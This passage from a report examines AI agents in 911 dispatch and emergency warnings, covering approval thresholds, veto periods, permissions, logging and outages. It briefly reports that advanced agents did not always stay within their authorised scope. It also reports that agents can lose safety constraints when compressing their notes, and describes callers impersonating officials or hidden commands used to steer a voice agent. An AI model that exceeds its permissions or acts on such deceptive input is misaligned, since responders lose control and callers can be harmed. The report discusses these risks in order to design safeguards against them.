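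The account also places the incident commander in the operations centre, although commanders usually work at the scene. An agency that bought C2AI would have to decide whose approval the agents should wait for, and what happens if the commander and the centre's staff disagree.

NVIDIA's website gives the agents a more active role, saying they can start coordinating a response through TAK to mobilise emergency teams, though possibly only after a commander approves. NVIDIA also describes simulated scenarios and synthetic training data. Leidos calls C2AI a system on its way to operational use and reports no measured time saving, so the gas explosion example illustrates the design but is not evidence of performance.

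### Exercises, pilots and a planning study

Emergency managers have also had a chance to design such tools themselves. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, runs a programme called Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research (EMOTR) for the Department of Homeland Security. In spring 2025 it held three exercises: one in Nashua, New Hampshire, on AI; one in Boulder, Colorado, on information sharing; and one in Seattle on integration between organisations. Participants included emergency managers, firefighters, police, Coast Guard personnel, and staff from utilities, universities and hospitals.

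The exercises that Betzsold, Otte and colleagues (2025) describe in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* were design workshops. Small groups first agreed what a tool had to achieve and what it must avoid. Pairs of participants then named a problem in their work, and facilitators kept asking why it arose. After demonstrations, participants built an imaginary tool from cards that described what it could do, what it looked like and how a person controlled it. Finally, they discussed how it might change their work and how someone might misuse it.

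The groups produced 13 profiles of tools, two of which lacked full information on feasibility and impact. All 13 came from discussions of mitigation, the work that reduces damage before a disaster. The researchers chose mitigation because it gets less attention than response. The profiles are useful evidence of what practitioners want and fear, but nobody used the tools, and the groups were not thinking mainly about an operations centre during a flood.

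Two of the Seattle profiles treat automation differently. One describes a tool that would fill in emergency alerts from live monitoring data, translate them, add pictures and suggest whom to warn, with people making the final decision. The other describes an AI agent that would rearrange a local government's website during an emergency, for example to put a boil-water notice at the top. Participants wanted this agent to work automatically, whatever the hour and whoever was on duty, because the people who update websites are often among the last to join a response.

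This boundary is reasonable. If the agent makes a boil-water notice too prominent on the website, staff can move it down before most residents see it, whereas an alert interrupts everyone at once. But the agent would still be publishing official safety information, and a notice for the wrong district could leave people drinking unsafe water.

The alert tool would also connect to other systems and automatically trigger measures such as closing a valve at a chemical plant. Betzsold and colleagues describe people making the final decisions but don't say whether that includes closing the valve. Participants worried that staff would stop checking the draft alerts, that bad data would get into the drafts, and that criminals would use the system to send false alerts.

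The laboratory's later work deals with infrastructure. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, survey ways to store and share data, protocols for exchanging messages between agents, gateways that control what agents can reach, and ways to record where data came from. These matter because an agent can't resolve a disagreement between agencies over which roads are closed if it can read only one agency's list. The survey leaves out the reasoning and application layers, so it barely addresses whether the connected agents would produce good plans.

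*From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026), presented at the European Geosciences Union's 2026 assembly, describes an "AI Situation Room" piloted by the humanitarian organisation iMMAP. The system, built around an agent named AISHA, scans sources, compares evidence, and produces several interpretations with confidence levels and stated assumptions. Human analysts check the work at critical stages.

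Offering several interpretations is a sensible response to the problem of a single tidy plan. If AISHA gives the manager of the flooded county two explanations for a river gauge that has stopped reporting, a broken sensor and a destroyed one, she has a reason to send someone to check. Pizzini and colleagues report that the system reduced cognitive overload and made analysts' judgements easier to trace. They say iMMAP piloted it in disaster and crisis-related settings, but they name no disaster and give no figures in their summary, so it is hard to know how much the agent contributed.

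EpiPlanAgent, a research system from 2025, applies the same idea to epidemics. It has several language-model agents write parts of a response plan, bases their drafts on official guidance, and tests the result in a simulation. Public health professionals tried it on outbreak scenarios in a controlled evaluation. Its developers reported that the plans were more complete, followed guidelines more closely and took far less time to produce than plans written by hand.

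Completeness and agreement with guidelines are easy to score but only partly measure whether a plan would work. A plan can include every recommended heading and still assume that a closed hospital is open. The time saving is more convincing, since a planner can use the hours saved to check such assumptions. The evaluation did not test any plan during an outbreak.

### What companies sell and what emergency managers want

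The Markle Foundation (2026) leads the AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE) initiative, which published two studies in August 2026. RAND, a research organisation, examined the market, and Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, asked practitioners what they needed.

Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) found 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies in their RAND study, *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*. They defined 45 areas of emergency management work and searched for products between October 2025 and March 2026, using language models, company databases, conference lists and recommendations. About a quarter of the products were built for emergency management, and companies or customers had documented using another quarter in disasters. Nearly half were general tools, such as translation services, that might be useful.

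More than three-quarters of the products for disaster response help staff follow or coordinate an incident. Several platforms used in operations centres now include AI assistants that summarise the incident boards, draft situation reports and answer questions in ordinary language. These functions correspond to the second step in the flood example and part of the third. But most products cover only a small part of a task, and there are few tools for coordinating several organisations. An office that wanted to cover every step would usually have to buy several products and connect them.

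Most offices may have too few staff to supervise five agents during a flood. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, cite research showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none. One person could hardly do the job while also answering the mayor. According to Jensen and colleagues, most products also stop working without an internet connection, which a serious flood may well cut, and 68% of the companies don't publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help.

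RAND's study describes the products available. The researchers relied almost entirely on public information and did not observe which products agencies use or how well those products perform. They say research is still needed on whether language models can effectively support emergency management tasks.

Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. In the first workshops, officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns named public information and warning most often as a critical function. One of them told Greenberg and Anderson that emergency managers will never succeed unless they get warnings right. (The claim is strong, but warnings are also the part of the job that residents see.)

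When participants later discussed where AI would help, they talked most about understanding the situation. They identified 40 uses, and described predicting a disaster's effects and combining information as especially valuable. Planning came up about half as often. The EMOTR participants suggest how this fits with putting warnings first. They said that alerts were often late because managers lacked the information to decide whom to warn and what to tell them, which they have to do before writing the message.

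Some participants in the Aspen Digital workshops said they already use language models for research, notes, translation, exercise scenarios and incident action plans, which set out objectives and assignments for the next period. One state official used an internal model to prepare requests for a federal disaster declaration, a kind of resource request, and said the work now took hours instead of several days. This is probably the clearest reported benefit, but it is one official's estimate, and officials still have to submit the requests the model drafts.

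Other staff use personal accounts because their employer has not approved a tool. They told Aspen Digital that they enter only public information. Managers were more worried about inexperienced colleagues who might not recognise a wrong answer. Someone who has never driven the road, for example, might not notice that a plausible evacuation plan includes an impossible route.

The AIDE Initiative's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) draws on both studies and describes a gap between the available tools and their adoption. The Markle Foundation plans pilots and further research. Until agencies or researchers publish results from such pilots, the case for AI agents in operations centres rests on designs, workshops and users' own reports.

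### Who writes and who sends a public warning

To issue a public warning, someone has to conclude that the danger is real, choose what people should do, draw the area on a map, and write, translate and release the message. AI could take part in any of these steps, and a mistake in one may not be visible in the others. For example, a well-written message could be sent to the wrong valley and cause a false alarm there.

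Companies already sell AI products that draft warnings. Jensen and colleagues list AlertMedia's AI assistant and COBRA KAI among tools that write, improve or translate emergency messages. They found that AI is used mainly to detect hazards, predict their spread and prepare content, while fixed rules or people mostly handle delivering alerts, issuing orders and moving people.

An official told Greenberg and Anderson that one city's public safety agencies were building AI into dispatch software to automate notifications when an emergency occurs, with a person approving each one. None of the AIDE or EMOTR material describes an agent that writes an evacuation warning and sends it to the public without a person's approval.

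Automatic rebroadcasting comes fairly close to AI issuing public warnings on its own. RAND lists a product called BEACON, which repeats government alerts on radio, television and streaming services, using AI-generated speech in several languages. An official has approved the original alert, but if nobody checks the translations, the software is publishing wording that the official has not seen and may not be able to read. A translation that turned "prepare to leave" into "leave now" could put thousands of cars on a road that the fire service needs.

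AI drafting still has advantages. A manager who has to warn three language communities at two in the morning can start from a complete draft. She can also prepare messages for likely floods months ahead and ask a native speaker to check them, leaving only the place and time to fill in. Templates can be prepared without AI, but few offices have enough staff to write and maintain them in every language.

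Delay also kills people. During the Eaton fire in January 2025, officials did not order western Altadena, in Los Angeles County, to evacuate until about nine hours after the fire started. Most of the people who died lived there. An agent with no power to send an evacuation order might still have saved lives by showing the right official the fire's movement and a drafted order at midnight. That depends on what the official was missing, because a draft helps little if nobody knows that the fire has reached the area.

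### Earthquake warnings that nobody approves

Earthquake early warning leaves no time for a person to approve each alert. An earthquake sends out fast waves, which do little damage, and slower waves that shake the ground hard. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves. A computer then estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, predicts the shaking elsewhere, and sends an alert by radio or data link, which travels much faster than the damaging waves.

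If an earthquake's damaging waves travel at 3.5 kilometres a second, they reach a railway 60 kilometres from the source after about 17 seconds. If detection and calculation take 6 seconds, the railway has 11 seconds left. A train that loses 3 miles an hour each second can slow from 70 to 37 miles an hour before the shaking arrives. If an operator spends 10 of the 11 seconds deciding whether to trust the alert, the train will have slowed only to 67.

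Operators therefore let alerts trigger equipment automatically. Bay Area Rapid Transit, the railway around San Francisco, slows its trains. Japan's high-speed lines cut the power, which applies the emergency brakes. Alerts can also open fire station doors before they jam, stop lifts at the nearest floor and close valves. In the same example, the damaging waves arrive 20 kilometres from the source after less than 6 seconds, so even these measures come too late there.

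Most of these measures follow fixed rules, such as applying the brakes when the predicted shaking passes a threshold. Engineers can test the system's response to thousands of recorded earthquakes. The system's success therefore gives only limited support to proposals to let an AI agent issue other warnings.

A simple calculation shows when acting without approval makes sense. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Acting is worthwhile if

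*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If slowing the trains costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 1,000, the railway should slow them whenever the chance of an earthquake exceeds 0.1%. For a town evacuation that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10, the threshold is 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a railway can tolerate many more false alarms than a mayor can.

A check makes *p* more accurate, but *L* may shrink while the person is checking. A ten-second delay removes nearly all the benefit of slowing a train. When forecasters expect a river to flood in twelve hours, a five-minute delay does very little harm, so there is time for a second person to look. Agencies will feel the strongest pressure to let software send the warning in cases between these two, such as a dam failure or a fast wildfire.

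### How false earthquake alerts arise

On 4 December 2025, the US Geological Survey's ShakeAlert system reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received alerts, and the agency later withdrew the report.

Earthquake warning systems guard against a single faulty sensor by waiting until several detect a signal. If each of four sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false signal in the same few seconds, and their failures were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be one in a trillion. Real failures are seldom so independent. Sensors may share a data link or a clock, or be exposed to the same thunderstorm, so a single problem can cause false signals from several of them at once.

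In January 2018, Japan's warning system wrongly combined two small, nearly simultaneous earthquakes into one much larger one. Google uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes. Its researchers reported in 2025 that thunderstorms had caused two false alerts and that a mass notification had caused another by making many phones vibrate at once.

Waiting for more sensors would prevent some of these errors, but it would also shorten every real warning. In the railway example, waiting two more seconds would mean the train was travelling about 6 miles an hour faster when the shaking began. A false alert that makes people shelter under a table for a minute is probably acceptable in a system that sometimes gives ten seconds' notice. False alerts do more harm if people start to ignore the alerts, or if a downstream agent treats a false alert as confirmed and begins requesting rescue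 teams.

### Los Angeles County, January 2025

Two days after the Eaton fire began, Los Angeles County meant to warn residents near a different fire, the Kenneth fire, to prepare to evacuate. The message instead went to phones across the county, which has nearly 10 million residents. It told people there was an evacuation warning in their area but didn't name the area. A correction followed about 20 minutes later. Some phones received further mistaken alerts over the next few days.

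No AI agent was involved. Representative Robert Garcia's office investigated and published its findings in May 2025. According to those findings, staff had drawn and saved the correct area in software from the company Genasys, but the area did not reach the federal system that sends alerts to phones, probably because of a network problem. The software did not warn staff that the area was missing.

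An approval step would not necessarily have caught this error, because a person had approved the right warning and the error arose between the approved map and the phones. An AI agent using the same link would have made the same mistake, however good its judgement about the fire. An agency deciding whether to trust an AI agent with warnings therefore also needs to test the alerting software, preferably with a broken connection.

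The wording made matters worse. If the message had named the Kenneth fire and the neighbourhoods near it, a resident forty miles away could have worked out that it was a mistake. Including these details is a simple safeguard, whether a person or an AI writes the text.

An agency can stop rebroadcasting an alert and send a correction, but it can't delete the alert from people's phones or make them forget it, and some will have already started packing. Some people will see the correction first, some will see only the alert, and some will distrust both. In January 2018, Hawaii took 38 minutes to tell residents by phone alert that a warning of an incoming ballistic missile was false. An employee had sent the warning during a drill, believing that the attack was real.

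AI could shorten this delay by drafting a correction alongside the warning, in case it is needed. A fixed rule might do more. Before release, the software could compare the population of the area staff drew with that of the area the distribution system is about to alert. In Los Angeles County, the second figure would have been close to 10 million for a fire on the edge of a few suburbs, and the software could have held the message and prompted staff to explain the difference.

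## Limits on what an agent may do without approval

An agency that buys an AI agent has to decide what the agent may do without approval. The agency might let the agent text a link to a caller, require a dispatcher's consent before it sends an ambulance, and bar it from handling public alerts. To set these limits, the agency needs some idea of how often the agent will be wrong and how much harm its errors will do.

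### How an early mistake spreads

Suppose software suggests classifying a man on a kitchen floor as "asleep, snoring", then giving the call a low priority, then sending an ambulance from the next district. A call-taker who is worried by the snoring can reject the description, and the suggestions that depend on it are withdrawn too. If she misses that error, she may still object to the distant ambulance.

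An agent that acts would record the man as "asleep, snoring", set the priority from that record, choose the ambulance from the priority, text the daughter that help is coming and end the call. Even if every step after the description worked as designed, the man would still get a slow response to a cardiac arrest.

Dispatchers can correct the record in seconds and send a closer ambulance, but they can't recover the minutes already lost. The daughter has also hung up, so they have to reach her again before they can ask her anything. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that two runs of an agent can be equally likely to fail and still differ greatly in how easily someone can repair the failure. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, but sending an email to the wrong person may not be. An agency therefore has reason to require approval just before an action that is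 hard to reverse, even if the agent seldom gets it wrong.

### Five steps at 98%

Suppose an agent turns speech into text, finds the address, classifies the problem, checks for an existing incident and opens a record. It does each of these correctly 98% of the time. If errors at one step are independent of errors at the others, the chance that all five succeed is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

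About one call in ten would contain a mistake. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, all five steps succeed in 86% of calls, and about one call in seven would contain a mistake.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show how much a small improvement in per-step accuracy matters over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time can take about 34 steps before its chance of a flawless run falls to half, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time can take about 69.

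The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that nobody corrects mistakes. In practice, an agent can read an address back to the caller, who can correct it. If such checks caught half the errors at each step, effective reliability would be 99% per step and about 95% over all five.

Errors are often linked. A bad phone line may cause errors in the transcript, address and classification of the same call. If each of five steps is wrong in 2% of all calls, the share of flawless calls could range from 90%, if every error falls on a different call, to 98%, if all the errors fall on the same calls. Linked errors can therefore leave more calls flawless while putting more errors in each bad call.

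An agent's mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues had language models look up numbers and keep a running total, and found that a model made more errors after they planted wrong answers in its earlier work. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided this effect. The task was artificial and the models date from 2025, but the result suggests that an agency should test what an agent does after an error as well as how often it makes one.

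*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. In one experiment it describes, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. A 90% success rate could therefore mean that an agent misspells a street name in one call in ten, or that it completely loses track of one call in ten.

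### The threshold for acting first

Let *p* be the probability that an action is right. Let *B* be the gain from acting at once when it is right, compared with waiting for a person's approval, and *C* the loss from acting at once when it is wrong. Acting first is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the agent should act before approval only if

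*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

*p* must exceed 0.9 if *C* is nine times *B*, but only 0.1 if *B* is nine times *C*. Doctors have long used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

The table applies the rule to several actions. The values of *B* and *C* are invented, and only the ratio between them matters.

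| Action before approval | *B* | *C* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text a link for reporting a noise complaint | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Send one of several free ambulances to a suspected cardiac arrest | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Send a district's last free ambulance to a minor fall | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Order an evacuation twelve hours before an expected flood | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Order an evacuation below a dam that may be failing | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

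If an agent texts a caller the wrong link, the caller usually only has to call again, so the agent needs only moderate confidence to send it. But the confidence required depends on what the message contains. A man with chest pain could die if a text tells him that someone will ring him tomorrow. An agency should therefore approve particular messages rather than texting in general.

For the ambulance, the relevant *p* is the chance that acting first changes what happens, not just the chance that the alert is real. About 18% of the Copenhagen alerts were real, which is above the 10% threshold in the table, but dispatchers soon recognised most of those arrests anyway. Only about one extra arrest was recognised for every 28 extra ambulances, which gives a *p* of 3.6%, well below the threshold.

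The flood evacuation has a threshold of 90%, compared with 10% in the earlier evacuation example. That example compared evacuating with staying put. Here the alternative is evacuating a few minutes later, after an official has looked at the evidence, so *B* is only the value of those minutes. If a dam were failing, those minutes could save many lives, and the threshold would be lower.

### Why the probability is hard to know

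A voice agent can hear every word correctly and still act wrongly. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a correct action: the speaker was addressing the agent, was entitled to ask for the action, and said what the agent heard. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all three hold is about 0.86. In the paper's worked example, a reversible action requires a probability of 0.85 and one that is hard to undo requires 0.97, so 0.86 is just enough for the reversible action but too low for the other.

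Unlike a household assistant, an emergency line is open to anyone, so whether the speaker is entitled to ask matters less than whether the report is true. But the agent still has to work out who is speaking. If a daughter is calling, a relative in the background might say "he's fine, leave him", and the agent could take this as her answer. Latif and colleagues cite a benchmark in which an audio model chose the right tool in 96–97% of ordinary cases, but stayed silent in only 1% of cases where a different person gave the same command. They treat this result as preliminary.

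Callers also correct themselves. An agent that sends an ambulance to number fifty as soon as it hears the number may miss "sorry, fifteen". In a simulation by Latif and colleagues, the agent acted on words the speaker later corrected in 2.4% of cases when it waited before risky actions, down from 38.6%. Waiting added 0.44 seconds. They have not confirmed this on recorded audio, but half a second is a short delay for getting the address right.

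Most AI models can attach a confidence score to an answer, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the answer is right nine times in ten. An agency has to check the scores against outcomes. It could do this within weeks for text messages, because the agent sends so many, but for evacuations it would have to rely mostly on exercises. If an agent made the right choice in 18 of 20 exercises, its true success rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Even if the score for each step is accurate, the scores do not combine into an accurate score for the whole series of steps, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

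*B* and *C* are value judgements, and people don't always apply them as the formula requires. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) reports how 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, responded to written cases. Fewer chose to treat as the benefits shrank relative to the harms, as the formula predicts. But a version that included intuition and regret fitted their choices better than calculation alone. A dispatcher who once missed a cardiac arrest may likewise approve ambulances more readily than a colleague just criticised by a manager for wasting one. If the agency writes down its values for *B* and *C*, staff and residents can at least dispute them.

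### Approval, veto and standing permission

An agency can require approval for each action, give a dispatcher a short time to veto it, or grant standing permission for actions that meet conditions the agency sets in advance, called action limits.

| | Approval for each action | Veto period | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | Nothing happens | The action goes ahead | The action has already gone ahead |
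| Who judges the particular case | The dispatcher | The dispatcher, if free to look | The agent, within the agency's limits |
| Main weakness | Help may wait for a busy person, who may then approve without reading | It protects least when staff are busiest | Nobody can foresee every case when writing the limits |
| Possible use | Cancelling a crew or issuing an evacuation order | Sending an ambulance that a dispatcher can recall | Answering routine questions |

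When an agent asks for approval too often, people start clicking to approve by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". The paper proposes checking every action against a list of blocked actions, then against a list of permitted ones, and sending whatever remains to a person. This is useful in a dispatch centre because the agent has to ask before using any new function that nobody has classified.

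A veto period lowers the threshold for acting, but by less when dispatchers catch fewer wrong actions. Suppose *C* is nine times *B*, and a dispatcher cancels 80% of wrong actions before they do any harm. The expected loss from a wrong action falls to 1.8 times *B*, and the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.64. If the dispatcher is busy and cancels only 20%, the threshold is 0.88, almost the same as without a veto. An agency could therefore suspend veto periods when the queue reaches a certain length, and require approval or narrow the agent's permissions instead.

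A system can also treat silence as refusal. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, an early assistant that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. If the user didn't answer, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared, though it waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help. That is suitable for scheduling meetings, but an unanswered question about a collapsed man should go to another dispatcher or a supervisor. The decision software that Latif and colleagues designed has the same problem, because it settles ties in favour of staying silent.

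Standing permission needs limits that software can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent escalates if its confidence is too low, if it cannot undo the action, or if the cost exceeds a set amount. A dispatch centre would also need to limit the total number of actions an agent takes without review. Each decision to send an ambulance may be reasonable on its own, but ten in five minutes could leave a district with none. The agent might be allowed to have no more than two dispatched ambulances awaiting a dispatcher's review at once, and be barred from sending the last one in the area without approval.

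It also matters whether an action increases or reduces the response. Wrongly raising a call's priority uses some capacity, but wrongly lowering it may leave a patient waiting without anyone knowing. An agency could let the agent open incidents and add crews without approval, but not close incidents or cancel crews. This wouldn't suit every shift, since extra responses tie up crews when few are free. As a starting point, though, it is easier to defend than letting the agent do both freely.

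When an agent stops, it should ask whoever can provide what it lacks. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models know when to ask, distinguishes missing permission from missing information. If the agent doesn't know the flat number, it should ask the caller. If it has the information it needs but isn't authorised to send a crew, it should ask the dispatcher for approval.

An agent may also be able to look something up before interrupting anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best number of failed searches before asking rises with the penalty for asking. The agent asks immediately when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. An agent can search several times before asking about parking permits, but it should involve a person at once when handling a possible cardiac arrest.

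### Motorola's position and Intrado's

Two large suppliers of American 911 technology have taken different public positions on these limits. When Motorola Solutions announced its purchase of Hyper in April 2026, it promised that its AI would act autonomously only when an agency's "pre-determined parameters" were met. The company also plans agents that use 911 calls and radio traffic to "take emergency actions", but it does not specify which.

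Intrado (2026) stated in June that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources, close an incident or make any other real-world decision without "explicit human authorization". This is doubtful as a description of current practice, because San Diego County's agent already reorders the queue and completes some calls alone. It makes more sense as a principle for how centres should work.

The best argument for Motorola's position is that a person's approval sometimes adds nothing. In June, Motorola Solutions announced an agent that translates speech between caller and call-taker in both directions. The company said waiting for a translation service causes a delay of over 70 seconds. A call-taker who speaks no Vietnamese can't usefully approve a sentence translated from Vietnamese. The only workable choice here is to give the agent standing permission to translate, perhaps with a human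 interpreter joining the call as soon as one is free.

Setting limits in advance can produce better decisions than asking a tired dispatcher to approve each action. Managers can consult crews, test the limits against past calls and apply them consistently. Agencies already accept preset limits for fixed-rule automation, which can alert a fire station without further human approval. The same approach could suit an AI agent whose accuracy the agency has measured for the task.

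One argument for Intrado's position is that few agencies have measured *p*. Without a reliable value, the threshold is little help, and a wrong dispatch or closure can kill someone. A plain ban is also easier for a small centre to apply and audit than a page of conditions. It covers combinations that nobody foresaw, such as an agent setting a priority that triggers a CAD rule to send the crew. It also limits what an attacker can achieve by deceiving the agent.

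Motorola's promise is only as protective as the parameters an agency sets, and those could let its agents do almost anything. Intrado's rule requires a person to authorise an action, but doesn't require that person to have enough information to judge it, information that London's call-takers lacked in 1992. "Explicit" authorisation most naturally means consent to each decision, but it could also mean a policy that a director signed months earlier, in which case the two companies nearly agree.

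Neither company's announcement reports a test comparing the two approaches, and both companies have products to sell. On the arguments alone, Intrado's rule is better for closing incidents, cancelling crews and warning the public. But if applied literally to every real-world decision, it would stop an agent from texting an opening time, and Motorola's approach is more sensible in that case.

### Software permissions and misleading callers

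The simplest way to limit an agent's actions is to write the limits in its instructions, but an agent can lose instructions. *The Horizon Gap* describes research on agents that compress their notes to save space during a long task. This compression can silently remove safety constraints the agent received at the start. Developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also reported in 2026 that advanced agents did not always stay within their authorised scope.

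The agency should enforce limits in the software that the agent uses. The agent's account in the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system could have permission to create an incident and add notes, but not to assign a unit. CAD could mark each incident from the agent as unconfirmed and exclude it from automatic assignment until a dispatcher accepts it. The agency also has to block other ways of dispatching a crew, because an agent that can't do so through CAD might still be able to message the fire station.

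These restrictions also help when a caller lies. People already deceive human call-takers, sometimes to send armed police to a victim's home. With an agent, a trick that works once may work on every call, including dozens at the same time. A caller might claim to be a fire chief and tell the agent to cancel a fire engine. If the agent's account can't cancel anything, the attempt fails even if the agent treats the claim as true.

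A centre should treat a caller's words as a report, never as authority to change the agent's limits. The agent could still act on background voices, televisions or deliberately hidden commands. In tests on recorded audio, Latif and colleagues added a separate step to decide whether to act, which cut the share of overheard conversation that the agent acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. With this step, the agent carried out 83–85% of valid requests, assuming that any questions it asked were answered successfully. This would be a useful improvement for a household assistant, but an emergency line would have to pass the remaining 15% or so of valid requests to a person.

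Intrado warns that AI helps criminals carry out ransomware attacks, phishing and floods of calls that block a centre's lines. An agent that answers many calls at once could absorb part of such a flood, but if it opened an incident for every call, it would flood CAD instead. A cap on new incidents per minute would limit this, with a person checking the excess so that a real disaster isn't mistaken for an attack.

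### Logs that show what happened

If a crew goes to the wrong house, the centre needs to find out which step failed, and a transcript alone won't show this. The log should link the recording to the agent's interpretation, the confidence score, the permission it relied on and the command it sent. If a dispatcher approved the action, the log should also show what was on the screen when they did. Latif and colleagues propose that every tool return its confidence, a measure of whether conditions suited it, and the audio it used. An investigator could then see, for example, that the address came from three seconds of overlapping speech.

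Some commercial products keep part of such a record. Motorola Solutions says its tool for writing police reports keeps a log of all AI suggestions. Suggestions are easier to log than actions, because an action may pass through several systems. If the agent texts a caller, the log should record whether the message arrived. If the agent requests an ambulance, the log should record whether CAD accepted the request once or twice.

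Logs can also help an agency decide whether to grant a permission at all. Users could set LookOut to display a red tick whenever it would have acted, without letting it act. A dispatch centre could do the same for several months, recording each ambulance the agent would have sent and comparing it with the dispatcher's choice and the crew's findings. The comparison would give an estimate of *p* for each kind of call without putting patients at risk. Supervisors would still need to examine the disagreements, because dispatchers also make mistakes.

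### When the agent or its connection fails

Nearly every American 911 centre had an outage in the previous year, according to Intrado's *2026 State of the 9-1-1 Industry Report* (2026). An earlier survey by the technology company Carbyne and the 911 association NENA found that outages were rising, according to Police1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout* (2025). Intrado and Carbyne both sell technology to these centres, and an outage may affect only one system for a few minutes. Even so, a centre that introduces an agent should expect to lose it at some point. Intrado also warns that centres using cloud systems need to pay more attention to "local survivability", the ability to keep working when the outside connection fails.

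If an agent tells a caller that an ambulance is coming and the connection drops before the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system receives the request, nobody at the centre will know that help was promised. The agent should therefore confirm help only after CAD has accepted the request, and the centre should keep a local list of calls in progress. If the agent stops responding, the telephone system should transfer its callers to a person and show that person any details the agent has already collected.

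If the dispatcher's screen fails during a veto period, her silence doesn't indicate approval, so the pending action should stop and trigger an alarm. When the connection returns, the agent shouldn't simply resume its unfinished work, because an ambulance request from 40 minutes ago may duplicate one that a dispatcher has since made by radio.

The centre also needs to be able to call in enough staff to take over during an outage, and the more calls the agent normally handles, the more staff that requires. If San Diego County's agent keeps 20% of about 1,100 daily non-emergency calls away from dispatchers, they would have to take about 220 more calls during a full day's outage. At the 71% that Motorola claims, they would have to take about 780 more, nearly as many as the centre's daily 911 calls.

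A written fallback plan that staff have never tested may fail when it is needed, as London's standby server did in 1992. A centre can test its plan by switching the agent off without warning on a quiet afternoon, with extra call-takers ready, and then checking every call that was in progress.

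## What changes for dispatchers and emergency managers

A dispatcher working with an agent spends less time reading what the software shows, deciding what it means and telling a crew, and more time checking, correcting and explaining what the agent has done. When a centre switches its agent off to test the fallback plan, it also tests its staff, who have to pick up calls halfway through using skills they may not have needed for weeks.

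### From relaying decisions to supervising an agent

The table below shows roughly what changes in the call about the collapsed father. The supervisor in the last column is whoever watches the agents, often an ordinary dispatcher.

| | With advisory software | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Staff learn the questions and codes | Staff also set action limits, such as which incidents the agent may open and when it must escalate |
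| During the call | The call-taker interprets the daughter's words, and the dispatcher picks a crew and briefs it | The supervisor watches several calls, answers requests for approval and takes over escalated calls |
| When something is wrong | The person who made the entry changes it | Somebody finds the agent's error, then every record and message that repeated it |
| Afterwards | Staff explain their own decisions | Staff explain a decision they didn't make, using the agent's log |

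Setting limits takes knowledge of both emergencies and software, which few people have. Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, interviewed six users of a system for public crisis management. The users said that people in their field knew a great deal about handling crises, but many lacked the technical knowledge to configure the system for their own organisation. A dispatch centre could easily have the same problem. A call-taker who knows that "sort of snoring" can mean a cardiac arrest may not know which setting would make the agent escalate it, and the vendor's engineer, who may know the setting, may not recognise the symptom. Sparks seems a sensible model because dispatchers there helped write the agent's transfer rules.

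Outcomes also get harder to explain. If a family asks why the ambulance took so long, a dispatcher can normally say what she heard and what she thought it meant. If she approved the AI's decision because the form looked right, she can only tell them that, which is a poor answer whatever its legal consequences.

Emergency managers may even have to explain the output of AI that they don't run. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a Domestic Preparedness article by Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello, who both work in the field, describes a hypothetical flash flood in a suburb. A forecasting system sends alerts straight to residents' phones, and a navigation app steers people around the flooded roads. Residents start to leave while the managers are still meeting to assess the situation. The managers then have to check the app's routes and make their own warning consistent with what residents have already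 read.

### What the person in the middle added

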